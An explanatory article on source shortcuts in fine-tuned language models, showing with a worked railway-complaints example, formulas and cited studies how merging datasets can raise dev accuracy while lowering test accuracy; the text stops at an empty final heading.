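# Source shortcuts in fine-tuned language models: why dev accuracy can rise while test accuracy falls, and how to check

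## What it means to learn the source instead of the task

A language model trained on text from several datasets can learn to recognise which dataset a text came from and guess its label from that alone. If nearly all the texts in one dataset carry the same label, the guess is usually right, and the model scores well without learning the intended task. The score drops on texts where the guess is wrong. Researchers have found this problem with hospital notes, news articles, interview transcripts and chest X-rays.

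Most of the language models at issue are fine-tuned, meaning that they first learned the general patterns of a language from a very large body of text and were then trained further, for one task, on a much smaller set of labelled examples. Labelled examples are usually scarce, so people look for more of them elsewhere.

A hypothetical railway company wants a model to sort incoming messages into complaints and everything else. Its staff label 2,000 emails from the company inbox, half of them complaints. These emails are the *target data*, the training examples collected for the task on which the company will test the model. Because 2,000 examples is not many, an engineer adds 6,000 posts from a public travellers' forum. About 90% of the posts are complaints, since people rarely post about trains that run on time. The forum is an *auxiliary source*, an extra dataset that someone collected elsewhere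 or generated with another model.

The engineer shuffles all 8,000 texts and sets 800 aside as the *dev set* (short for development set, also called the validation set). The other 7,200 are the *training set*. The engineer uses the dev set to choose settings, pick the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and decide which data to keep. The *test set* is a separate body of labelled text that the engineer uses only to estimate how well the finished model will do. It may come from a completely different source. Suppose that here it holds 1,000 messages from a new feedback page on the company's website, which runs on the same software as the forum, and that half of them are thanks, questions and reports of lost umbrellas.

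Suppose a rule ignores what the passengers wrote, labels every forum-style text a complaint, and labels the emails by coin toss. The dev set contains about 600 forum posts and 200 emails. The rule gets about 540 of the posts and 100 of the emails right, or 80% overall. On the feedback page, where every message looks like a forum post, it scores 50%.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

A model can follow such a rule only if the texts contain clues to their source, and they usually do. Here are three invented examples. The last is from a batch of polite enquiries that the engineer had a language model write and is thinking of adding.

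| Dataset | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Company inbox | Dear Sir or Madam, my train on 4 March arrived 50 minutes late and I missed my connection. Yours faithfully, P. Hollis. Sent from my phone | Complaint |
| Travellers' forum | Re: Re: Re: the 17:32 // no heating AGAIN, stood the whole way // Posts: 214, Joined: 2011 | Complaint |
| Language model | Subject: Inquiry Regarding Bicycles. I hope this message finds you well. I am writing to ask about: (1) folding bicycles; (2) tandems. | Not a complaint |

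Even with the middle of each text covered, the salutation, the post count or the numbered list shows which dataset it came from. These are *source artifacts*, which include any trait of a text that reveals its dataset, such as formatting, house style, length or a recurring phrase. Artifacts do damage only when the model learns a *source shortcut*, a rule that predicts the label from source artifacts instead of from the content the task is about. For example, the feedback page might receive this message: "Re: umbrella // found it, thanks to the guard at York // Posts: 3, Joined: 2026". A model with a *content rule*, one that uses the evidence the task is meant to test, would recognize a thank-you note, but a model with a source shortcut would label it a complaint because of its format.

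The more general sense of "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned location instead of shape. As they point out, you can't tell the two rules apart using test data from the same pool as the training data. Researchers call such data in-distribution (or i.i.d.), and call data that differ systematically from the training pool out-of-distribution.

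### Where the idea comes from

In text, shortcuts can arise within a single dataset. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit assigned labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It labeled 67% of one standard benchmark, SNLI, correctly, and about 53% of another, MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. The workers had developed habits, such as writing "nobody" or "never" when asked for a contradiction, and Gururangan and colleagues called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) again found accuracy moderately above chance on both benchmarks, using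 a probe that relies only on the surface structure of the text.

An annotation artifact comes from how people wrote the examples within one dataset, whereas a source artifact distinguishes one dataset from another. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of problems with datasets, traced many shortcuts to annotation artifacts. One of the leading examples in Geirhos and colleagues (2020) was a source shortcut, though the paper didn't use that term. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from each hospital's rate of the disease.

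Medical researchers call this problem "confounding by provenance" when it occurs in text. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) formally defined it in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* and credited the first observations to two papers their group had published in 2021. In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. Here the confounder is the source, which affects both the words in a text and how often each label appears.

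### Four conditions for harm

A source shortcut lowers the test score only when four things hold together:

1. The text reveals its source.
2. In the training data, the source predicts the label.
3. The dev set shares that link between source and label.
4. The test set breaks it.

A text's source is easier to detect than a human reader would think. In *Crossing the “Cookie Theft” Corpus Chasm*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) worked with transcripts from two studies in which people described the same picture. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, to detect dementia and to identify which study a transcript came from. On unseen transcripts from the target study, it identified the study perfectly in nine of ten runs and with about 98% accuracy in the other. The researchers had looked through random samples beforehand and noticed no systematic difference between the two studies.

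The link between source and label can be partial or total. In the clinical notes that Ding and colleagues used, 41.1% of notes from one hospital recorded drug abuse, compared with 19.8% from the other, probably because of how each site had sampled its notes. *Transformer-based deep neural network language models for Alzheimer’s disease risk assessment* (Roshanzamir, Aghajan and Soleymani Baghshah, 2021) describes a collection of interviews with a total link. Patients and healthy people both did a picture-description test, but only patients did the other tests. Roshanzamir and colleagues estimate that a classifier that is right 80% of the time on the picture test could reach about 92% on the whole collection by answering "patient" for everything else, without getting any better at detecting Alzheimer's disease. Their own counts give nearer 91%.

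A model that learns the source will still score well on a dev set drawn from the same shuffled pool. Du, He and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, that shortcuts of every kind help on dev and test sets that share the training distribution. According to *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), the common 80/20 split of one dataset cannot detect a shortcut because both parts contain it equally.

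People tend to assume the last condition when they should check it. Ding and colleagues varied it. They trained on notes from two hospitals, with half of the notes positive at one and a fifth at the other, then built over a thousand test settings with different proportions. With simple word features, the ordinary classifier's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.95 down to 0.87, falling as more of the positive test notes came from the hospital that had supplied few in training. When the link between hospital and label was stronger in the test data than in training, the ordinary classifier slightly outscored a version adjusted for provenance, so a source shortcut can also raise a test score. A test set from elsewhere may not expose a shortcut either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering datasets and found that models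 trained on most of the datasets other than SQuAD, a standard benchmark, relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself.

If one condition fails, the extra data may help. Guo and colleagues added hundreds of transcripts from healthy people, all from the second study, which tied source to label about as strongly as possible. Accuracy on the test set still rose from 79.8% to 82.1% once they gave the rarer dementia cases more weight in training. The test set had no transcripts from the second study, and half the people in the study it came from had dementia, so knowing the source neither helped nor hurt.

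Even with all four in place, harm is only possible, because the model may not use the shortcut. The best count of how often harm occurs comes from image classifiers. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained X-ray classifiers on one hospital's data, then on that plus a second hospital's, and tested on both hospitals. They tracked the worst accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Adding the second hospital lowered that figure in 43% of settings, even though the test data included that hospital. Compton and colleagues warn that a correlation in the training data does not guarantee that a model uses it.

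### Why this is not data leakage

People often confuse source shortcuts with data leakage, which also produces scores that are too good. Leakage means that training used information that won't be available when the model is in use. The simplest example in text is a document that appears in both the training set and the test set, so the model has in effect seen the answer. A source artifact, however, is still present when the model is in use. Forum posts will still look like forum posts, but how often they are complaints will change.

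Leakage and source shortcuts need different repairs, because a split with no leakage can still contain a source shortcut. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. In a careless split, 19.4% of the test documents also appeared word for word in the training set. Verma removed the duplicates, the topic labels and the agency's name, but the classifier's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The agency's house style was still present throughout the text. Verma counts the agency's name as leakage too, and usage varies, but by the definitions above it is a source artifact.

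### A gap between scores, and scores that move apart

Two observations tend to make people suspect a source shortcut, but they aren't equally strong evidence. One is a dev score higher than the test score. The other is a change to the training, such as adding a source, that raises the dev score and lowers the test score. Some invented results for the railway company show the difference. The dev and test sets are the same in every row.

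| Training data | Dev accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emails only | 78% | 72% |
| Emails and call-centre notes | 83% | 77% |
| Emails and forum posts | 88% | 63% |

Dev accuracy exceeds test accuracy in every row. Adding the call-centre notes leaves the gap at six points and improves accuracy on both sets, so it would be a mistake to discard them because of the gap. Only adding the forum posts raises dev accuracy while lowering test accuracy.

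Gaps between dev and test accuracy are common and have many causes. The test texts may be harder or their labels noisier, and choosing the best of twenty checkpoints by dev accuracy inflates that accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. Du and colleagues cite a fall of more than 20% for BERT between familiar and unfamiliar test sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) merged 18 text datasets and compared accuracy on held-out texts from a dataset included in training with accuracy on the same dataset when it was excluded. The differences ranged from about 1 to 25 points. Fomin attributes part of them to source shortcuts, but the size of a gap doesn't show how much of it shortcuts explain.

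Dev and test accuracy moving in opposite directions is more telling because it is less usual. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found, mostly with image models, that scores on familiar and unfamiliar data rise and fall together across a wide range of architectures, training set sizes and training times. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) documented several exceptions. In a recent exception from Verma, this time in text, a fine-tuned language model beat a simple word-count classifier on familiar news (F1 of 0.999 against about 0.99) but lost badly to it on unfamiliar topics (0.69 against 0.94, with the shares of real and fake news matched). This shows that the pattern occurs in text, but not that an added source caused it, because the comparison was between two models and the topics had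 changed.

Even a clear rise in dev accuracy alongside a fall in test accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned the source. Two training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices, can score a few points apart. The forum posts might have bad labels. The dev set may also have changed. Guo and colleagues caution that their cross-validation scores with and without the added study are not comparable, because the added transcripts went into the validation data as well. The engineer needs a *source ablation*, which means training again without the forum posts, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results on the same dev and test sets over several seeds.

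## How fine-tuning comes to rely on a source

A source shortcut becomes possible when the engineer merges the railway company's two datasets, because their *class priors* (the share of each label in a dataset) differ. Within either dataset, the source doesn't help to identify complaints, because every text in the inbox is an email and every text from the forum is a post.

| | Complaints | Everything else | Share that are complaints |
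|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Forum | 5,400 | 600 | 90% |
| Merged | 6,400 | 1,600 | 80% |

In the merged data, forum posts make up 84% of the complaints but only 38% of everything else. A post count at the foot of a message didn't help predict complaints within either dataset, but in the merged data a message with one is more likely to be a complaint. Compton and colleagues saw the same kind of link appear between disease and hospital when they pooled chest X-rays.

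Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split a guess based on source artifacts into two factors: how common the label is in each source, and how well the text reveals the source. For the railway company the formula comes to this:

P(complaint | style) = P(complaint | forum) × P(forum | style) + P(complaint | inbox) × P(inbox | style)

"Style" here means whatever in the text doesn't depend on the label. If the style makes it 99% certain that a message came from the forum, the chance of a complaint is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 90%. If the style gives no clue, the chance is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, which is the overall 80%. If both sources had the same class prior, the chance of a complaint would be the same for every style.

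Class priors often differ between sources because of how people gathered the texts. Tan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects discussions of end-of-life wishes in hospital notes. One set of notes comes from palliative care specialists and the other from a random sample of emergency admissions. Such discussions are common in the specialists' notes, but if the hospital later starts screening everyone, the rate in those notes will fall and the system will flag notes that contain none.

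On the merged data, though, using the source improves predictions. Suppose the wording of a message is four times as likely in an ordinary enquiry as in a complaint. In an email, where the odds start out even, the chance of a complaint is then 20%. In a forum post, where the odds start at nine to one in favour of a complaint, the chance is still 69%, so "complaint" is the best guess. That guess becomes a mistake only on the feedback page, where the odds start out even again.

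### Why the easier cue wins

During fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to each label. The *loss* on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label, and training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on which part of the text the model used to arrive at that probability.

A model that ignored the text and always predicted an 80% chance of a complaint would have an average loss of 0.50. A model that had learned only to tell forum from inbox, and predicted 90% or 50% accordingly, would have a loss of 0.42. Accuracy would not show this improvement, because calling everything a complaint already scores 80% and the source alone can't beat that. A perfect content rule would bring the loss close to zero, so training eventually favors it, but the model may learn to use the footer long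 before it learns to recognize a complaint.

Researchers separate these two advantages. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls them *predictivity*, the share of training examples on which a feature gives the right label, and *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use the feature. Availability has no agreed formula. Some researchers measure it by how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, others by how well a simple linear classifier can read the feature from the network before any training. However it is measured, availability varies widely. The features planted in the texts for *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) include a dollar sign at the start, which is easy to detect, and an even number of spaces among the first 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), which a model can hardly extract at all.

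*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that image networks sometimes favoured an easier feature over a harder one that predicted the label better. The networks also suppressed features they weren't using, sometimes even ones that predicted the label perfectly.

A toy model in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) illustrates the timing. It has two features. One always determines the label, and the other matches the label except in a fixed share of examples, where it is flipped. A simple linear rule can classify every example correctly. Yet if 10% of examples are flipped, for instance, accuracy tends to stay at 90%, the most the unreliable feature alone can give, for many training steps before the model learns the reliable one. The fewer the flips, the longer this lasts.

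### When every added example has the same label

Now suppose the engineer takes the 6,000 posts from the forum's complaints board, so that all of them are complaints. Two rules would fit the merged data perfectly. The first is to classify every message by its content. The second is to label anything that looks like a forum post a complaint and classify only emails by their content. The rules would give different labels only for a forum post that isn't a complaint, and the 8,000 examples include none. Only the first rule would work on the feedback page.

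Training is likely to drift towards the second rule. With this kind of loss, each example pushes the model's output in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct label. When the model gives a forum post a 50% probability of being a complaint, the gap is 0.5. Once the footer alone has raised that probability to 99%, the gap is 0.01, so the push is a fiftieth as large. The posts then have almost no further effect on training. The engineer added them to provide more examples of complaints, but the model mostly learns the footer from them. It learns about the content of complaints largely from the original 2,000 emails.

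The batch of machine-written enquiries would also bias the model, but towards "not a complaint", because every enquiry in it has that label. A furious customer's message that opens with "I hope this message finds you well" might then never reach the complaints desk.

### Why a perfect content rule may not be enough

Longer training often fails to remove a shortcut, even when the content determines every label and some examples contradict the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, on deliberately easy tasks, and checked the results on image networks. Their running example is telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. They found two separate causes.

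They call the first one *geometric skew*. A large set of examples contains more hard cases than a small one, so a classifier needs larger weights to get them all right by a clear margin. Training tends towards the smallest weights that achieve this. Learning the animals' shapes well enough to classify every picture would take large weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by putting some weight on the background, which classifies most pictures correctly, and learning shape only well enough for the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

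Their theorem puts limits on the weight w that the background receives. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for everything. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If the minority is so small that r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Swapping the background then moves the score by at least 1.6, which is more than the margin of about 1, so the classifier gets the animal wrong. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and w has to be zero.

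*Statistical skew* comes from stopping early. At the start of training, the loss is about the same on every example, so the first steps follow the average across examples. If the background agrees with the label in 90% of pictures, these steps push the model toward relying on the background with a strength of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it agrees in half, there is no push. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the background's share of the decision fades only as fast as one over the logarithm of training time. At that rate, the share left after 1,000 steps does not halve until step 1,000,000.

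Nagarajan and colleagues tested this second cause by itself. They made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that didn't, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new awkward cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the lopsided set still relied more on the cue. In the researchers' linear models, removing both skews eliminated the reliance. They don't expect deep networks to behave as neatly, and they warn that other kinds of failure occur in harder tasks. The second cause still seems likely to matter in fine-tuning, which commonly stops after three or four passes over the data.

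### What pretrained models do with a few counterexamples

In the inference benchmark MultiNLI, two sentences that share most of their words usually carry the label "follows". In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted just 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples in which the first sentence contained every word of the second but the second didn't follow.

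HANS is a set of sentence pairs built so that the word-overlap rule fails. BERT scored 49.9% on it without pretraining, no better than chance, and 62.5% with pretraining. The largest model, pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

The pretrained models also needed counterexamples to avoid the shortcut, but they could learn from a small number of them. Tu and colleagues tested whether pretraining alone was enough by removing counterexamples from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. When the cut reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were near chance too. Removing the same number of examples at random did no harm.

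The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on what it has to learn. In a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the training data had 247 counterexamples, which were pairs of questions that used the same words in a different order and had different meanings. On a test set of such pairs, no pretrained model scored above 43%, and a model without pretraining scored 41%. The sentences in these pairs are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each type, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the reordered questions.

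Counterexamples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on the MultiNLI dev set levelled off after about three passes over the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

### Tests on newer models

BERT is small and old by now, but larger models have the same weakness, though less predictably. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples followed a misleading pattern. They compared supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce the correct answer, with two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, DPO and KTO. These are some of the accuracies on normal test questions, averaged over the three models:

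| Pattern in the correct training answers | Supervised, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain a word such as "the" or "number" | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 |
| Reading: never come from the first 30% of the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 |
| Reading: are always "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 |

The word cue in maths had no effect. Supervised fine-tuning's performance collapsed in the last row, which most resembles an auxiliary source with only one label. DPO looks much safer, but its reading scores were low to begin with, and it made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at 0.00002. Lighter training may explain some of DPO's resistance. KTO, which also made a single pass, fell from 0.307 to 0.200 on the same task.

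An engineer still can't predict from this which cue a model will use when two fit the data equally well. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested that by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Models favoured the grammatical rule only after abundant pretraining. More recently, researchers ran a similar test on a much larger scale, mainly with the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3. They arranged two features in a two-by-two grid, such as Spanish or English against code or prose, and trained on one diagonal, with Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. Then they tested on the other diagonal, Spanish prose and English code. In this example, the model put Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, which showed that it had learned to classify by language.

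The researchers ran 1,326 contests, using 37 features and both diagonals. A single number for each feature, its "feature strength", predicted most of the results, much as chess ratings predict games. On pairs not used to calculate these numbers, the stronger feature won 92% of the time. The strongest features included language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, 0 for o and so on), and the weakest included whether the text contained lies and whether it gave harmful advice. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the training runs ended with the model giving one answer to almost everything, and a different seed sometimes changed the winner. The researchers left most of the execution to AI agents and estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is right.

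A dataset's usual phrasing can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 simple facts. They gave each kind of fact, such as facts about countries or genres, its own sequence of parts of speech. The models completed facts correctly 92 to 94% of the time in their usual pattern, but only 40 to 51% of the time in a pattern from another kind of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly mattered as long as the pattern stayed the same. However, Shaib and colleagues had kept the wording neutral, with phrases like "is related to", so the models had to rely almost entirely on the pattern to identify which kind of fact a sentence called for.

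Shaib and colleagues also tested a real merged collection, FlanV2, which joins many datasets and gives each its own fixed set of prompt templates. On one of these datasets, tweets labelled by sentiment, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with its "own" templates and 0.48 with the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they didn't know which template had gone with which example in training. They counted a template as the model's own if the model had answered correctly with it, then reworded the templates slightly and compared the two groups. Some gap was bound to appear because they had sorted the groups by the model's success.

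### When a model ignores the source

A model may make little use of an available source cue if the task is easy. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on three merged text collections in which about 20% of the examples from one source were positive and about 80% from the other, then tested with the rates swapped. They measured accuracy on the combination of source and label where the classifier did worst. For detecting drug abuse in the social-history section of a clinical note, where the text often mentions it outright, this accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.87 when they first discarded examples until the two sources had equal rates. Predicting from a patient's notes whether the patient would die is much harder, and accuracy was 0.37 with unequal rates and 0.47 with equal ones. The gap for hate speech was also ten points. Three collections are too few to show that task difficulty explains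 these differences, since the collections differ in other ways too.

A cue does less damage when it is less closely tied to the label. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added the word "honestly" to all five-star restaurant and shop reviews, to none of the one-star reviews, and to a rising share of those in between. BERT's accuracy was 63% when the test reviews followed the same scheme and 36% when they reversed it. They also estimated how strongly the word itself pushed BERT towards five stars. When they cut all the shares by a fifth, this effect shrank by two-thirds.

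Larger models were not always more robust in the same experiment. On these reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 0.56 in F1 and the 7-billion version lost only 0.04, but the smaller model lost more when the task was to recognise emotions. Changes of style, which are closer to a real source artifact than a planted word, also misled every model. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual register to match their emotion labels. When the match was reversed, Llama 3's score fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

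When the task is hard and the cue is strong, counterexamples are the best protection against the model relying on the cue. In the railway company's data, these are the 600 forum posts that aren't complaints. In the two-by-two experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data, so 600 should help about as much among 60,000 posts as among 6,000. The researchers also added all of one missing combination, such as English code with the label for code, and tested the model on the last one, Spanish prose. The model got the last combination right in 69% of pairs. It tended to fail when the unwanted feature was much stronger, and the extra examples made almost no difference against leetspeak, which alters the entire text. A forum's house style is much less obvious than leetspeak, but it can also affect every line of a post.

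## Why dev accuracy can rise while test accuracy falls

A source shortcut replaces the content rule on some of the texts, so its effect on a score depends on which of the two is right more often there. Suppose the content rule gives the right label with probability c on every text, whatever its source. After the railway company adds the forum posts, the model labels a share a of the dev messages and a share b of the test messages by their source instead. On those messages, the source cue is right with probability p_dev in the dev set and p_test in the test set. The scores are then

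dev accuracy = (1 − a) × c + a × p_dev = c + a(p_dev − c)

test accuracy = (1 − b) × c + b × p_test = c + b(p_test − c)

Without the shortcut, both scores would be c, so the shortcut changes dev accuracy by a(p_dev − c) and test accuracy by b(p_test − c). Dev accuracy rises and test accuracy falls exactly when a and b are positive and p_dev > c > p_test.

In an invented example, the content rule is right 80% of the time and the model labels half of each set by source. The cue is right 90% of the time in the dev set and 50% in the test set. Out of 1,000 dev messages, the model gets 400 of the 500 it labels by content and 450 of the 500 it labels by source, so the score goes from 80% to 85%. Out of 1,000 test messages it gets 400 and 250, and the score drops to 65%. Here is that case with three variations, all with c = 0.80 and a = 0.5:

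| p_dev | p_test | b | Dev accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 85% | 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 85% | 82.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 75% | 65% |

When b is zero, the dev score is five points too high, but the test score doesn't fall. This could happen if the feedback page ran on different software and its messages looked like neither source, so the cue didn't affect the model's predictions.

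When p_test is 0.85, the shortcut raises both scores. On the feedback page, the model predicts a complaint whenever it uses the shortcut, so p_test is the share of complaints among the messages it labels that way. If that share were 85%, the company would see a better test score even though the model mislabelled every thank-you note among those messages. With this content rule, the test score falls only if the share is below 80%.

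The possible loss in test accuracy is also much larger than the possible gain in dev accuracy. Dev accuracy can rise by at most a(1 − c), while test accuracy can fall by as much as b × c. If the content rule is right 95% of the time, dev accuracy can rise by at most 5 points, but test accuracy can fall by as many as 95.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the content rule is equally reliable on every text. A model is more likely to rely on the source when the content is hard to interpret. Suppose the content rule is right on 95% of the easy half of the messages and 65% of the hard half, for an average of 80%. If the model uses the source only on the hard half, dev accuracy rises to 92.5% and test accuracy falls to 72.5%. A selective shortcut like this raises dev accuracy more and lowers test accuracy less than the simple formula predicts. When the formula is applied to a real model,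 c has to be the content rule's accuracy on the texts where the model uses the source.

### How large the trade can be

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Their three tasks were judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news by topic, and sorting film plots by genre. For each task they created a misleading cue in three ways: inserting a word tied to the label, letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the cue, and selecting examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label. The cue was stronger in one half of the training data than in the other, and they reversed it in the test data.

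They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises cues whose link to the label varies between the two halves. Ordinary training had the higher dev accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and the lower test accuracy in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Three of the nine show how little the dev scores give away:

| Task and origin of the cue | Dev, ordinary | Dev, penalised | Test, ordinary | Test, penalised |
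|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, inserted word | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Film genre, hidden factor | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| News topic, selected examples | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |

Ordinary training scores 2.2 points higher on the dev set in both film-genre rows, but on the test set it scores 58.1 points lower in one row and 6.9 points lower in the other.

These conditions are harsh, because a real test set seldom reverses a cue completely. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a final linear layer on top of a small frozen language model, so a fully fine-tuned model might behave differently. Still, the direction of their result agrees with theory. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that learning a misleading feature can lower the loss on familiar data, but not on data where that feature varies independently of the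 real one.

### The composition trap

Dev accuracy can also rise without any change in how the model handles the target data. This happens when the engineer adds a source and then draws a new dev set from the merged pool, as many data-preparation scripts do by default.

Suppose the railway company's dev set starts as 200 emails, and the model gets 156 of them right, or 78%. The engineer then merges in the forum posts and again sets aside a tenth of the data as the dev set, which now has 200 emails and 600 posts. The new model still gets 156 emails right, and it gets 540 posts right by labeling every post a complaint. The dev score rises to 696 out of 800, or 87%, even though the model is no better at emails than before.

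The model could even have become much worse at emails without lowering its dev score. With 540 posts right, it needs to get only 84 of the 200 emails right to match the old score of 78%. That is 42% accuracy on the emails, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A hard source has the opposite effect. Suppose the engineer adds 2,000 badly transcribed call-centre notes instead, and they raise the model's accuracy on emails from 78% to 82%. If the model gets only 60% of the notes right, its accuracy on a dev set of half notes and half emails is 71%. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would throw out a useful source.

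Dev accuracy can rise because the dev data changed, even when the model has also learned a real shortcut, which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), an image study, strengthened the link between trucks and their colour in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased data, while a standard detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. The drop is good evidence that the model relied more on colour. The rise is less informative, because the biased test data changed along with the training data, and a stronger colour cue makes trucks easier to recognise by colour.

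Keeping the same dev messages throughout, or at least reporting accuracy on the emails separately, prevents changes in the dev set's composition from distorting the comparison. But the shortcut still raises the score on any forum posts in the dev set.

### What happens when the dev score makes the decisions

An engineer choosing among several models usually keeps the one with the highest dev score. If two models have equally good content rules and p_dev is above c, the model with the higher dev score uses the source more.

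The shortcut can also lead an engineer to choose a checkpoint with a worse content rule. Suppose one checkpoint ignores the source and is right 84% of the time on both sets. Another labels half the messages by source and the rest by a content rule that is right 80% of the time, as in the first row of the invented example. The engineer keeps the second checkpoint because it scores 85% on the dev set, but it scores 65% on the test set. The same thing can happen when the engineer chooses the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or any other setting that affects how much the model relies on the source.

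Choosing the data mixture this way is even riskier, because the composition trap also applies. If accuracy stays at 78% on emails and 90% on posts, and the engineer redraws the dev set for each mixture, the score is 84% with 2,000 posts, 87% with 6,000 and 88.8% with 18,000. An engineer who chose by this score would always favor adding more posts.

Teney and colleagues studied this kind of selection in fine-tuned text models. They trained a very small version of BERT to sort abstracts of research papers into 172 categories, using five training methods with ten seeds each. After every epoch (one pass over the training data), they recorded accuracy on familiar abstracts and on unfamiliar ones from a different period. In each run, they marked the epoch with the best score on each set. There was a clear trade-off between the two scores, both among the epochs of a run and among the methods. They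 concluded that validation on familiar data is a poor guide to when to stop training and which model to choose.

They found a similar trade-off when classifying online comments as toxic or not, where a comment's topic, such as religion or gender, misleadingly predicts the label. Here the second score was accuracy on the combination of topic and label that the model classified least accurately. The two scores usually peaked at different epochs. The trade-off was minimal when they trained only a final layer on top of the frozen model, which suggests that fine-tuning the whole network contributed to it.

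There is no general rule about whether to stop fine-tuning earlier or later. Some evidence supports stopping early. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that pretrained image networks, partway through fine-tuning, did better on unfamiliar data than their scores on familiar data would predict. Teney and colleagues say that fine-tuning gradually removes this advantage. But BERT kept improving on HANS, the sentence pairs built to defeat the word-overlap rule, long after its dev accuracy had levelled off.

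### Why earlier studies missed the inverse pattern

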